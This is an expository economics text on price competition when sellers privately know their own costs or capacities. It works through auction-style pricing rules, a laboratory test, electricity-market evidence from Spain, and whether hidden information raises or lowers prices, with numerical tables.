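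More elastic demand also lowers prices. With two sellers and all costs equally likely, a seller with a cost of 0.25 charges 0.625 if buyers want a fixed quantity, 0.50 if demand is linear, and about 0.44 if s is 2.

### A laboratory test

In *Price Competition Under Cost Uncertainty*, Abbink and Brandts (2005) tested Spulber's model with groups of two, three and four sellers who met repeatedly. According to Lagerlöf, demand was linear and costs were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 99, so the design matches the table above except for its scale. The equilibrium market price on this scale averages about 55 with two sellers, 43 with three and 36 with four.

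As the model predicts, market prices fell when there were more sellers and stayed above marginal cost on average. But they were below the equilibrium level for every group size. In the working-paper version, Abbink and Brandts add that sellers in pairs priced less aggressively than those in groups of three or four.

The low prices are surprising because sellers who meet repeatedly have a chance to keep prices up together. Risk aversion is one possible explanation. A high price wins the sale only if rivals charge even more, so a cautious seller will accept a smaller margin for a better chance of a sale. Lower prices benefited buyers, but sometimes a seller with a higher cost undercut the most efficient one, which wasted resources. This can't happen in the equilibrium, where all sellers use the same pricing rule and the price rises with cost. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the total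 gain to buyers and sellers was close to the equilibrium level.

The experiment supports the model's prediction about the number of sellers better than its prediction about the level of prices. Estimating sellers' costs in this laboratory by assuming equilibrium pricing would have overestimated their margins and so underestimated their costs.

### When rivals may be absent

Sellers may also not know how many rivals they have. A carpenter who quotes for a job often can't tell whether the homeowner has asked anyone else. An online seller can count the listings for a product, but it can't tell which of them the buyer has looked at. Rasmusen's model of absent sellers covers any number of rivals, and Janssen and Rasmusen extended it in 1998 to more general demand and to products of different quality. Suppose there are n sellers without costs, a buyer will pay up to v for one unit, and each seller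 is active with probability a. A seller that charges p wins if every rival is either absent or dearer, so its expected profit is

p × [1 − a F(p)]^(n − 1)

Here F(p) is the chance that an active rival charges no more than p. A seller that charges v wins only if all its rivals are absent, and earns v(1 − a)^(n − 1) on average. Every other price it might charge must earn the same, which gives

F(p) = (1/a) × [1 − (1 − a)(v/p)^(1/(n − 1))]

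for prices from v(1 − a)^(n − 1) up to v.

If v is 100 and each seller has an even chance of being active, two sellers charge between 50 and 100, as in the earlier example. With three sellers the lowest price is 25, and with four it is 12.50. When at least one seller is active, the buyer pays about 67 on average with two sellers, 43 with three and 27 with four. Janssen and Rasmusen found that total profit falls as the number of sellers grows, steeply at first and then more slowly. The fall is sharper than in Cournot's model and resembles the pattern Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) found in real markets.

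An absent seller is in effect a seller with an infinitely high cost, so this too is a model of unknown costs. Its prices are random because there are only two possible costs, and the same happens when both costs are finite. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 30 or 90 with equal probability, and a buyer will pay up to 120 for one unit. A high-cost seller charges 90. If a low-cost seller always charged the same price, a low-cost rival could undercut it by a cent, so low-cost sellers pick a random price between 60 and 90. A low-cost seller charging just below 90 beats only a high-cost rival, so it earns 60 half the time, or 30 on average. At 60 it always wins and also earns 30.

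If there were more possible costs between 30 and 90, a seller with any given cost would randomize over a narrower range of prices. If every cost in between were possible, each cost would lead to a single price. So whether sellers randomize in theory depends on how many possible costs the modeller assumes, and a model with just two can make prices look more erratic than they are.

### Related costs

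If sellers buy the same materials, a high cost for one suggests high costs for the others. A seller's own cost then affects both its margin and its beliefs about rivals, which makes it harder to show that prices must rise with cost. A high-cost seller loses less from a missed sale, but it also expects its rivals to charge more, which changes how many sales it would lose by raising its price.

Economists have proved that equilibria in which each seller's price never falls as its cost rises exist under quite general conditions, but these equilibria can involve implausible prices. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) gives an auction example that can be restated in terms of prices. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 8, prices are whole numbers, one seller's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the other's lies between 3 and 8. In one equilibrium, the first seller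 always charges 2 and the second always charges 3. The second seller never wins, so it loses nothing by charging 3. But if it did win, it would almost certainly make a loss, whereas charging 8 would never be worse and could be better. Its price is therefore weakly dominated, the same problem that arose when costs were known and unequal.

He and colleagues rule out such prices by requiring each seller's rule to remain a best response when rivals occasionally make mistakes. In their example, the second seller would then worry about winning at 3 by accident. They call the result a perfect monotone equilibrium and prove that one exists in a class of games that includes Bertrand competition with affiliated costs, where, roughly, a higher cost for one seller makes higher costs for the others more likely. The theorem gives no formula for the prices and doesn't establish that the equilibrium is unique.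 Spulber showed that it is unique when costs are independent and sellers are identical.

### Differentiated products

When products differ, demand is logit and costs are known, the first-order condition is a = c + μ/(1 − s), where s is the seller's share of buyers. If A doesn't know B's cost, it doesn't know B's price or its own share, and it has to maximise (a − c) × E[s], where E is the average over B's possible prices. A small price rise reduces the average share at the rate E[s(1 − s)]/μ, so the condition becomes

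a = c + μ × E[s] / E[s(1 − s)]

If B's price is certain, this is the same as the earlier formula. Otherwise, A's margin depends on every price B might charge, with more weight on those at which A would sell a lot. B's pricing rule must satisfy a similar condition at each of B's possible costs.

In the earlier example, both products had a quality of 2 and μ was 0.25. Suppose each seller has a cost of 1 or 1.20 with equal probability and knows only its own. In equilibrium, a low-cost seller charges about 1.52 and a high-cost seller about 1.62. If costs were known, a low-cost seller would charge 1.47 against a low-cost rival and 1.53 against a high-cost one. Its price under private information is closer to 1.53 because its rival doesn't know its cost is low and so competes less hard. Neither seller randomizes its price, even though only two costs are possible, because a one-cent cut attracts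 only a few extra buyers.

Liu, Sun and Xu studied private costs with logit demand in *Bayesian Nash equilibrium in price competition under multinomial logit demand* (2025), and allowed a seller's beliefs about its rivals to depend on its own cost. Höhener and Bichler report that the 2025 paper's proof of a unique equilibrium relies on strong monotonicity, which roughly means that a seller's own price affects its incentives more than its rivals' prices do. Liu, Sun and Xu's numerical work suggests that this condition can fail in relevant cases. Several equilibria might then exist, but the equilibrium might still be unique, because the condition may not be necessary for uniqueness.

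*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium and Its Application* (Liu, Su and Xu, 2024) models sellers who face logit demand but don't know the distribution of an outside shock. They estimate it from samples and guard against errors in the estimate. Because they are uncertain about demand rather than rivals' types, each seller chooses a single price instead of a rule with a price for every type.

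Sellers may also not know how their rivals' types are distributed, although all the equilibria above assume that they do. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) includes a simulation in which two sellers learn this distribution over time. They face logit demand from two groups of customers, the larger of which (80 per cent) is less sensitive to price. As the number of rounds increased, the sellers' pricing rules approached those they would use if they knew the distribution.

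## How do sellers price when rivals' capacities are unknown?

Somogyi and colleagues point out that an online ticket seller usually doesn't know how many seats its competitors still have for the same concert. Hotels can't see how many empty rooms their rivals have. Sellers in these markets may all know roughly what an extra sale costs, but each knows only its own capacity.

A seller that doesn't know its rival's capacity can't tell how much it would sell if the rival undercut it. This problem doesn't arise when only the rival's cost is hidden. Suppose buyers want 1 unit in total and each of two sellers can supply 0.7. The seller with the lower price sells 0.7 and the other sells the remaining 0.3, whatever their costs are. A seller's cost affects only the price it prefers, and therefore its chance of having the lower price. Its capacity also affects how much each seller sells. If the lower-priced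 seller had 0.9 units instead of 0.5, it would sell all 0.9 and leave its rival 0.1 instead of 0.5.

### The pricing rule

Fabra and Llobet (2021), in *Auctions with Privately Known Capacities*, derived equilibrium prices for two sellers who each know only their own capacity. They had in mind wind and solar farms, which cost almost nothing to run but whose capacity depends on the weather. Buyers want 1 unit in total at any price up to a cap P, and both sellers have the same known cost c. Each seller's capacity is an independent draw from a distribution that both know. G(k) is the probability that a capacity is at most k, and g(k) is the density. Capacities range from k_min to k_max, and two sellers with capacity k_min can together serve the whole market.

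Each seller offers a price, and the seller with the lower price sells first. Most electricity markets then pay both sellers the market-clearing price. A pay-as-bid auction instead pays each seller the price it offered, which is closer to what happens when shops post prices.

Suppose for now that larger sellers charge less, so that the pricing rule b(k) falls as capacity rises. A seller with capacity k then undercuts every smaller rival and sells all k units. Every larger rival undercuts it, and a rival with capacity x leaves it 1 − x units. Its average sales are

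S(k) = k × G(k) + L(k), where L(k) = ∫ (1 − x) g(x) dx, taken from k to k_max

The term L(k) is the part that comes from leftover buyers.

If the seller raises its price slightly, it earns the increase on all its average sales. But a rival with almost the same capacity, which used to be slightly dearer, may now be slightly cheaper. Against that rival the seller's sales drop from k to 1 − k, a loss of 2k − 1 units. The flatter the pricing rule, the more such rivals a given price rise lets in, so the chance of this loss is g(k) divided by the slope of the rule. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal:

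S(k) = (b(k) − c) × (2k − 1) × g(k) / (−b′(k))

Rearranging gives the rate at which the margin shrinks as capacity rises:

−b′(k) / (b(k) − c) = (2k − 1) g(k) / S(k)

As with unknown costs, the price at one end of the range completes the solution. A seller with the smallest possible capacity expects every rival to undercut it. It can only serve leftover buyers, and it charges them the cap. The full rule is therefore

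b(k) = c + (P − c) × exp(−∫ (2x − 1) g(x)/S(x) dx), with the integral taken from k_min to k

For example, suppose costs are zero, the cap is 0.5 and capacities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Then S(k) is (1.5k² − 1.5k + 0.495)/0.4, and the right-hand side of the equation for the margin becomes (2k − 1)/(1.5k² − 1.5k + 0.495). The top of this fraction is two-thirds of the derivative of the bottom, so the integral is a logarithm and the rule is

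b(k) = 0.5 × [(1.5k² − 1.5k + 0.495)/0.12]^(−2/3)

A seller charges 0.50 if its capacity is 0.5, 0.38 if it is 0.7, and 0.24 if it is 0.9. The table shows what a seller with a capacity of 0.7 would earn at other prices if its rival followed this pricing rule.

| Price | Chance of being cheaper | Average sales | Expected profit | Price × chance of being cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0 |
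| 0.462 | 0.25 | 0.363 | 0.168 | 0.116 |
| 0.382 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| 0.303 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.170 | 0.227 |
| 0.240 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.168 | 0.240 |

Profit is highest at a price of 0.382, as expected, but a seller that always charged 0.24 would earn only about 2 per cent less.

### Why larger sellers charge less

The last column of the table gives the value of slightly more capacity. A seller uses an extra unit only when its price is below its rival's, so the unit earns, on average, the price times the chance of being cheaper. This amount is zero at the price cap and rises as the price falls, so low prices are worth more to large sellers than to small ones.

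At a price of 0.50, a seller with a capacity of 0.6 and one with a capacity of 0.8 would each earn 0.150, because each would serve only leftover buyers, who take 0.30 units on average. At 0.24, each would sell its full capacity, earning 0.144 for the smaller seller and 0.192 for the larger. Of these two prices, the smaller seller therefore prefers 0.50 and the larger seller prefers 0.24.

When capacities are known, the larger seller tends to charge more because more buyers are left for it after its rival sells out. In this market, two sellers with known capacities of 0.8 and 0.6 would set random prices averaging about 0.38 and 0.35 respectively. When capacities are private, the larger seller charges less, at 0.30 compared with 0.46 for the smaller one. Both sellers have the same beliefs about their rival and expect the same number of leftover buyers at the price cap, so they differ only in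 how much they can sell when they are cheaper.

The result also conflicts with the common intuition about market power that a seller with more to sell gains more from a higher price. Fabra and Llobet (2023), in *Fossil Fuels and Renewable Energy*, explain that this intuition comes from models in which each seller's demand falls smoothly as its price rises. In their own model, a seller whose rival undercuts it is left with a fixed number of buyers, so it wants the highest possible price whatever its capacity. It charges less only because its rival might set nearly the same price, in which case a slight price cut wins 2k − 1 extra units, where k is the seller's capacity. A large seller gains more units from this cut, both because it has more to sell and because a rival that charges the same price must be equally large and would leave it few buyers if it were undercut.

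### Why the equilibrium needs no random prices

With known capacities in the middle range, sellers randomized their prices to keep each other indifferent. If capacities are private and can take any value in a range, a rival can't keep a seller indifferent at every capacity. Suppose the rival randomized so that a seller with 0.70 units was indifferent between two prices. A seller with 0.71 units would strictly prefer the lower price, because it can sell the extra 0.01 units only when its price is below the rival's.

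The price ranges used by sellers with different capacities can therefore overlap only at an end point. But if only sellers with exactly 0.70 units used a given range, a rival would almost never charge a price within it. Such a seller could charge the top price in the range without losing sales, so it would have no reason to charge less. Sellers with many different capacities can't all charge the same price either, because each would gain by undercutting it slightly. Fabra and Llobet conclude that every equilibrium has one price for each capacity and that the price strictly falls as capacity rises.

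### Offers under uniform pricing

In a uniform-price auction, a seller's offer affects what it receives only when the other seller is cheaper. The dearer seller then sets the price for both. A higher offer therefore brings in more money only on sales to leftover buyers, so L(k) replaces S(k):

−b′(k) / (b(k) − c) = (2k − 1) g(k) / L(k)

L(k) is smaller than S(k) for every seller above the minimum size, so offers fall faster as capacity rises. In the example the rule is

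b(k) = 0.5 × [(0.9 − k)/0.4]^8 × [0.6/(1.1 − k)]^12

| Capacity | Pay-as-bid offer | Uniform-price offer | Expected profit, pay-as-bid | Expected profit, uniform-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.193 | 0.196 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.221 |

A seller with a capacity of 0.7 offers its output at about 0.25 under uniform pricing, compared with 0.38 under pay-as-bid. The largest possible seller offers its output at cost because its rival is certain to set the price, but it still earns more than any smaller seller.

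Prices in this model are higher when the wind is weak because the sellers have market power. If both offered their output at cost, the price would equal cost on calm and windy days alike, since together they can always cover demand. Sellers also make higher offers when demand is higher. If the whole range of possible capacities shifts upward, the average price falls gradually, and it reaches cost once either seller could always serve the market alone. Fabra and Llobet expect investment in wind and solar to lower electricity prices in this way, with some market power remaining until there is a lot of spare capacity.

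The uniform-price auction has other equilibria that are worse for buyers. One seller can always offer at the cap while the other always offers close to cost, regardless of their capacities. The high bidder gains nothing by undercutting such a low offer, and both sellers receive the cap. Fabra and Llobet set these equilibria aside, partly because the sellers would have to agree on who makes which offer. Excluding them is reasonable when the sellers are strangers, but firms that bid against each other every day might manage to agree. In the example, buyers would then pay 0.50 a unit instead of an average of about 0.355. The pay-as-bid auction has only the symmetric equilibrium.

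### When a seller withholds output

If a seller's capacity exceeds total demand, uniform pricing gives it a reason to hide some of that capacity. Suppose demand is 1 unit, the seller can supply 1.2 units at no cost, and its rival asks 0.20. If the seller offers all 1.2 units at a price of zero, its offer covers the market and the price is zero. If it offers exactly 1 unit, it still sells 1 unit, but it receives 0.20 because the rival's offer now sets the price.

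The auction in this model sets the price at the lowest rejected offer when the accepted quantity exactly equals demand. Under a different rule for this case, the seller would offer slightly less than 1 unit, with almost the same result. The 0.2 units the seller withholds would not have been used anyway, so withholding them raises the price without reducing the amount sold. If both sellers have more than 1 unit, each offers 1 unit at cost, and the price equals cost.

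A seller with less than 1 unit gains nothing by withholding. If its price is lower than its rival's, the rival sets the market price anyway, so offering less only reduces its sales. If its price is higher, it serves the leftover buyers however much it offers. This argument depends on Fabra and Llobet's rule that sellers can't offer less than the smallest possible capacity, which they justify on the grounds that a regulator would recognise such an offer as deliberate withholding. Without that limit, a seller might be able to create a shortage and push the price to the cap.

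Sellers in a pay-as-bid auction have no reason to withhold capacity, because each receives the price it bids regardless of how much it offers for sale. Even the largest seller bids above its cost.

### Why the two formats pay differently

Offers are higher in the pay-as-bid auction than under uniform pricing, yet buyers pay less. In the example, the higher of the two accepted offers averages about 0.43 under pay-as-bid and 0.355 under uniform pricing. But only the smaller seller receives the higher offer under pay-as-bid, while both do under uniform pricing. Buyers therefore pay an average of 0.351 a unit under pay-as-bid, compared with 0.355 under uniform pricing. Fabra and Llobet proved that sellers always receive more under uniform pricing in this model, although the gap in this example is only about 1 per cent. Withholding widens the gap when capacities can exceed demand.

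The gap comes from how profit grows with capacity. A seller of the smallest possible size earns 0.150 under either format, because it serves the demand its rival leaves, at the price cap. As capacity rises, profit grows by what an extra unit earns when the seller is cheaper, which is the seller's own offer under pay-as-bid and the rival's higher offer under uniform pricing. A seller with 0.7 units is cheaper half the time. It offers 0.38 under pay-as-bid, while the uniform price when it is cheaper averages 0.42, so its profit grows faster under uniform pricing.

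This holds for other distributions too. If the two formats gave a seller the same profit at some capacity, its higher offer under pay-as-bid would earn more from leftover buyers, so its profit when it is cheaper would have to be larger under uniform pricing. That is the part of profit that grows with capacity, so at slightly larger capacities the seller would earn more under uniform pricing. Fabra and Llobet describe the same effect in terms of incentives. When a large seller is cheaper, its rival may still be fairly large and may therefore have made a low offer. Under uniform pricing, this weakens the incentive to compete by making winning less attractive.

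When only costs are private, and they are independent, sellers expect the same profit under both formats. Suppose both sellers are known to have 0.7 units. Under either format, the low-cost seller sells 0.7 and the high-cost seller sells 0.3, so a seller with a given cost expects the same sales in both. If its cost rises by a cent, its expected profit falls by a cent times those sales. A seller with the highest possible cost always sells 0.3 units at the cap. Expected profits are therefore equal at the highest cost and change with cost at the same rate, so they are equal at every cost. Sellers make lower offers under uniform pricing, but the higher price paid to the winner exactly offsets this.

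The ranking can also reverse. Holmberg and Wolak found in 2018 that pay-as-bid auctions pay sellers more than uniform-price auctions when sellers' private costs tend to rise and fall together. But if a single private signal determines both a seller's cost and its capacity, and sellers with lower costs have more to sell, uniform pricing again pays more. A regulator who wants the cheaper format would therefore need to know what private information sellers have.

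### Evidence from Spanish power plants

These results matter in practice only if owners know more about their capacity than their rivals do. Electricity companies can have this advantage because they measure the weather at their own sites and know when they have scheduled maintenance.

Fabra and Llobet collected two years of hourly output from six renewable plants in Spain, together with the owners' forecasts at the time of bidding. They first predicted each plant's output from public information, including the grid operator's national forecast and the weather agency's forecast for the province. These predictions explained 52 per cent of the variation in output. Adding the owner's forecast raised the figure to 83 per cent and cut the standard deviation of the error from 18 to 11 per cent of the plant's maximum output. With the owner's forecast included, the national forecast added very little.

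The improvement is large, but it measures the owners' advantage over the public, not over their competitors. A competitor with a wind farm nearby may have its own measurements, so the gap between rivals could be smaller. Fabra and Llobet also suspect that larger firms know more about their rivals than smaller firms do, which the model doesn't allow for. The data cover only forecasts, so they don't show whether companies lower their offers on windy days as the rule predicts.

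The owners' remaining errors are a limited problem for the model because the day-ahead market sets prices using the quantities that companies commit to, and a company knows exactly what it has committed. Letting each seller name only one price is a more serious simplification. Spanish companies may divide a plant's output into as many as 25 steps with different prices, although they rarely use more than three.

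Many companies also own gas plants, whose capacity is well known and whose fuel is expensive. In *Fossil Fuels and Renewable Energy*, Fabra and Llobet find that prices are higher if one company owns all the renewable plants and the other owns all the gas plants. When gas is needed to meet demand, the gas company knows its rival will undercut it, so it charges the price cap. If each company owns some of both, similar plants compete to set the price, and it falls. A company's private information about its wind output then also affects the price it asks for electricity from its gas plants.

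### Are larger sellers really cheaper?

Somogyi and colleagues cite studies in which sellers with more available capacity charge less. Construction firms with spare capacity bid more aggressively for road contracts, while airlines with fewer seats left and hospitals with less spare capacity charge more. The only exception they know of is the American corn seed market, where sellers without capacity limits charge more. They argue that private capacities can explain the general pattern.

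A seller may also charge more because it wants to save scarce capacity for a better sale later. An airline that sells one of its last seats today can't sell it tomorrow at a higher price, so it has a reason to charge more even if every rival can see how many seats it has left. A construction firm may likewise save its last free crew for a better contract. *Dynamic Pricing with Uncertain Capacities*, by Janssen, Garcia and Shopova, studies pricing when stocks like the airline's are hidden. *An Experimental Study on Sequential Auctions with Privately Known Capacities* (Corazzini, Galavotti and Valbonesi, 2019) reports this motive in a laboratory experiment. Subjects bid for two contracts in turn, and those with more capacity asked for less in the first auction. Subjects with little capacity seemed to understand that winning early would use it up, but they did not recognise that early bids could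 reveal information about capacity.

A seller's planned price can also affect its capacity. Montez and Schutz (2021) modeled shops that choose their stock and price together, without seeing each other's stock. A shop that plans a sale orders a lot, and one that plans to charge a high price orders little. Somogyi and colleagues consider this model better suited to retail, where shops reorder often, and their own better suited to industries such as manufacturing, where capacity changes slowly but part of it may be unavailable.

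### When buyers respond to the price

In Somogyi and colleagues' model, two sellers with no costs post prices, each knowing its own capacity but not its rival's, and demand D(p) falls as the price rises. If demand didn't respond to price, the model would match the pay-as-bid auction with zero costs. They first show that if revenue, p × D(p), is strictly concave, there is no symmetric equilibrium in which larger sellers charge more. A seller that charges the highest price serves leftover buyers, so extra capacity helps it little, while at a lower price it can use more of that capacity. If charging the highest price were worthwhile for the largest seller, it would therefore be even more worthwhile for the smallest.

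The smallest seller therefore charges the highest price, which is the monopoly price for the demand it expects its rival to leave unserved. Suppose demand is 1 − p and each seller's capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The rival's capacity averages 0.5, so the smallest seller maximises p × (0.5 − p) by charging 0.25.

Prices need not fall steadily as capacity rises. Larger sellers prefer lower prices only if the price times the chance of being cheaper rises as the price falls, as it does in the table for the pay-as-bid example. When demand is fixed, this condition always holds in equilibrium. When demand responds to price, a price cut also attracts extra buyers, some of whom a higher-priced seller can serve. A cut can then be worthwhile even if it barely improves the chance of being cheaper, and a small seller may find it as attractive as a large one does.

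Somogyi and colleagues give an example with demand of 1 − p in which each seller has either 0.2 or 0.3 units. If 85 per cent of sellers are small, small sellers charge 0.60 and large sellers draw random prices below that. If only 80 per cent are small, a small seller would gain by charging slightly less than 0.60, so the prices of small and large sellers are no longer cleanly separated. In the equilibrium constructed for this case, small sellers still charge exactly 0.60 over 99 per cent of the time and never charge less than about 0.59. In a second example, one seller has 0.75 units, the other usually has 0.5, and demand is 1 − ap. The steady decline can fail once a exceeds 0.15, so demand that responds only a little to price can be enough to break the pattern.

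They prove that if demand and the distribution of capacities are both concave, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium in which prices fall with capacity. Concave demand means that each further price rise loses at least as many buyers as the one before. A concave distribution means that larger capacities are never more likely than smaller ones. They acknowledge that this second condition is more restrictive. It may suit a wind farm that often produces little and rarely a lot, but not a factory that normally runs at full capacity and occasionally breaks down. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so prices may still fall with capacity in a market of such factories, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

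How strongly sellers compete depends on their capacity relative to demand. Suppose demand at the going price is 0.6 units and a seller faces a rival of its own size:

| Each seller's capacity | Sales if slightly cheaper | Sales if slightly dearer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |

With 0.25 units each, both sellers sell everything, so neither gains by undercutting the other. Each sets its price by weighing the extra revenue per sale against the buyers it might lose if a larger rival undercuts it. With 0.50 units each, charging less than the rival brings 0.40 extra sales, and the sellers compete much as bidders do in an auction. Any such equilibrium must include some sellers in this middle range, because if even the largest seller could always sell everything while charging more than its rival, sellers would raise their prices until that was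 no longer true.

A seller with 0.70 units can't sell all its capacity even when it charges the lower price. Slightly more or less capacity wouldn't change its profit at nearby prices, and it is indifferent among a range of them. If some sellers are this large, there are infinitely many equilibria, including ones in which price doesn't fall steadily with capacity, but Somogyi and colleagues show that each seller's profit is the same in all the equilibria they identify. Even if the model is correct, an economist might therefore find no link between capacity and price among very large sellers.

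### Sellers that offer whole price schedules

Suppliers who sell to a business often quote a schedule of prices for different quantities instead of a single price per unit. *Nonlinear Pricing Competition with Private Capacity Information* (Nazerzadeh and Perakis, 2016) studies two suppliers who each offer a retailer such a schedule without knowing the other's capacity. The retailer sees both schedules and decides how much to buy from each supplier.

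This market also has an equilibrium without random prices, but its prices don't depend on the suppliers' actual capacities. Each small additional unit of supply has its own price, which depends on how much the retailer values that unit and on the distribution of capacities. A supplier with a lot to sell therefore doesn't need to mark down every unit to attract business, as it would with a single price. The supplier with the larger capacity still sells everything it has.

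## Does knowing less about rivals raise or lower prices?

Sellers with equal, known costs compete the price down to cost, while sellers who know only their own costs charge more than cost. Spulber concluded from this contrast that "asymmetric information appears to reduce competition". He reasoned that a seller can price just below a higher-cost rival only if it knows that rival's exact cost. Several later economists repeated the claim, and some described private information as a solution to the Bertrand paradox.

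Lagerlöf replied that the contrast changes two things at once, because sellers in Spulber's model don't know each other's costs and those costs can also differ. When costs differ, a low-cost seller earns a margin even if everyone knows every cost. A fair comparison lets costs differ in both cases and changes only whether sellers know each other's costs. Below, costs are "known" if every seller sees all of them and "hidden" if each seller sees only its own.

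Lagerlöf (2012) explained in *Does Cost Uncertainty in the Bertrand Model Soften Competition?* that Spulber's intuition also covers only half of the seller's problem. A seller that can't predict its rival's price may lose margin by charging too little, but may also lose the whole sale by charging too much. Which risk matters more depends on the details of the market.

### Hansen's proof

The answer for independent costs was already in print when Spulber wrote. Hansen had compared two ways for a buyer to choose between two sellers. In an open auction, the sellers undercut each other in public until one drops out, so the low-cost seller wins at a price equal to its rival's cost. That is also the price when costs are known. In a sealed-bid auction, each seller names one price without seeing the other's, as in Spulber's model. Hansen proved that the sealed bids give the lower expected price.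 The proof has three steps:

| Expected prices compared | Result | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known costs: elastic demand against fixed demand | Equal | The loser's cost never exceeds the winner's monopoly price |
| Fixed demand: known costs against hidden costs | Equal | Independent costs from the same distribution |
| Hidden costs: fixed demand against elastic demand | Lower when demand is elastic | Buyers who buy less at higher prices |

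The first row holds because, when sellers know each other's costs, the winner charges its rival's cost whether or not buyers respond to the price. It would charge less only if its monopoly price were below that cost, which Hansen ruled out by assumption.

The second row is the revenue equivalence theorem, a standard result about auctions. It holds for the same reason that uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions paid sellers equally when only costs were private. The seller with the lower cost makes the sale in both cases, so expected profits and prices are the same. Independence matters because a seller's cost would otherwise also change its beliefs about its rival.

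The effect in the last row, which Rasmusen noted, determines whether knowing less about rivals raises or lowers prices. A seller that doesn't know its rival's cost charges less when demand is elastic than when the quantity is fixed, because a higher price also reduces how much it sells if it wins. When costs are known, the winner's price depends on its rival's cost instead, so elastic demand does not have this effect.

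### Two sellers with uniform costs

Suppose each of two sellers has a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and buyers want 1 − p units at price p. If each seller knows only its own cost, a seller with cost c charges (1 + 2c)/3, by the pricing rule derived earlier. If both sellers know both costs, the lower-cost seller charges its rival's cost or its own monopoly price of (1 + c)/2, whichever is lower. The table compares the two cases when the lower-cost seller has a cost of 0.20.

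| Rival's cost | Price if costs are known | Winner's profit | Price if costs are hidden | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.467 | 0.142 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.467 | 0.142 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.467 | 0.142 |
| Average over all costs above 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.467 | 0.142 |

Buyers do better with known costs when the two sellers' costs are close together and worse when they are far apart. On average, they do better with hidden costs. In a sealed auction for a fixed quantity, a seller charges what it expects its rival's cost to be, given that the rival's cost is higher than its own. A seller with a cost of 0.20 would therefore charge 0.60. Elastic demand lowers this price to 0.467.

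Averaging over the winner's cost as well gives the following results, which come from Lagerlöf's formulas.

| | Hidden costs | Known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected price, linear demand | 5/9 (0.556) | 7/12 (0.583) |
| Industry profit, linear demand | 1/9 (0.111) | 5/48 (0.104) |
| Consumer surplus, linear demand | 1/9 (0.111) | 5/48 (0.104) |
| Expected price, fixed demand | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Hiding costs lowers the price by about 5 per cent, yet the sellers earn more. When costs are hidden, the price depends on the winner's own cost rather than the loser's, as it does when costs are known, so a low-cost seller charges less and sells more. This increases the gains from trade, and buyers and sellers share the increase. Hansen found that both sides gain for broad classes of demand, and thought this might explain why buyers so often use sealed bids in procurement.

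This example violates one of Hansen's assumptions because the loser's cost is above the winner's monopoly price half the time. This lowers the average known-cost price to 7/12, from the 2/3 it would be with fixed demand. That could have reversed the result, but 7/12 is still above the hidden-cost average of 5/9. Lagerlöf proved that the same ranking holds for linear demand with any number of sellers and the whole family of cost distributions he studied. With four sellers, the average price is 0.36 if costs are hidden and 0.39 if they are known.

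### When one seller is usually cheaper

Hansen also assumed that both sellers draw their costs from the same distribution. Lagerlöf dropped this assumption and solved the model by computer. One seller's cost is a single draw from the uniform distribution, and the other's is the lowest of several draws, up to 20.

The weaker seller adds a smaller margin at any given cost because it usually faces a low-cost rival, so it sometimes undercuts a seller that could have produced more cheaply. When the stronger seller has 20 cost draws and the weaker has one, this happens about 18 per cent of the time. It wastes resources and can't happen when sellers know each other's costs. Even so, hiding costs lowers the price and raises consumer surplus by more than it does between equal sellers.

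When one seller is stronger than the other, hiding costs no longer benefits both. The weaker seller gains, but the stronger one loses because it can't price just below its rival's cost and be sure of the sale. If the two are unequal enough, industry profit falls because the stronger seller loses more than the weaker one gains. These are numerical results for one family of distributions, so they may not hold for others.

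### When costs move together

Independent costs are a restrictive assumption, since competing sellers often pay the same wages, interest rates and energy prices. If all sellers have exactly the same cost and know it, the price equals that cost. If each seller has only its own estimate of the cost, prices will probably be higher, which would make Spulber right that knowing less raises prices.

Lagerlöf built a model that covers the cases in between. With two sellers, each receives a signal, z_A or z_B, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A's cost is

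c_A = (1 − w) × z_A + w × z_B

and B's cost has the same form with the letters swapped. The weight w measures how much a seller's cost depends on its rival's signal. At w = 0 costs are independent, and at w = 0.5 both sellers have the same cost, the average of the two signals.

A seller now has to allow for the winner's curse, because when it wins, its cost is higher on average than it first estimated. Suppose sellers A and B have the same cost, equal to the average of their two signals, and A's signal is 0.20. B's signal averages 0.50, so A first estimates its cost at 0.35. But A wins only if B's signal is above 0.20, and such signals average 0.60, so A's cost when it wins averages 0.40. If A based its price on the first estimate, it would earn less than it expected.

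In equilibrium, sellers take this into account. With linear demand the pricing rule is

p(z) = A + (1 − A) × z, with A = 1/3 + w/6

When the cost is common, a seller with a signal of 0.20 charges 0.533 and loses money if B's signal is above about 0.867. The winner makes a loss one time in six. Lagerlöf calls this a weak version of the winner's curse because the seller's expected profit is still positive. Winning against nine rivals would be a stronger sign of a high cost than winning against one, but in this model adding sellers still lowers prices for any given weight.

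The table compares average prices for different weights. The average cost is 0.50 throughout.

| Weight on rival's signal | Correlation between costs | Average price, signals hidden | Average price, signals known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.611 | 0.500 |

The two prices are equal when the weight is 1/(2 + √7), or about 0.215. At higher weights, knowing less about rivals raises prices. The correlation between the two costs is about 0.51 at a weight of 0.215, so Hansen's result fails only when costs are fairly closely related.

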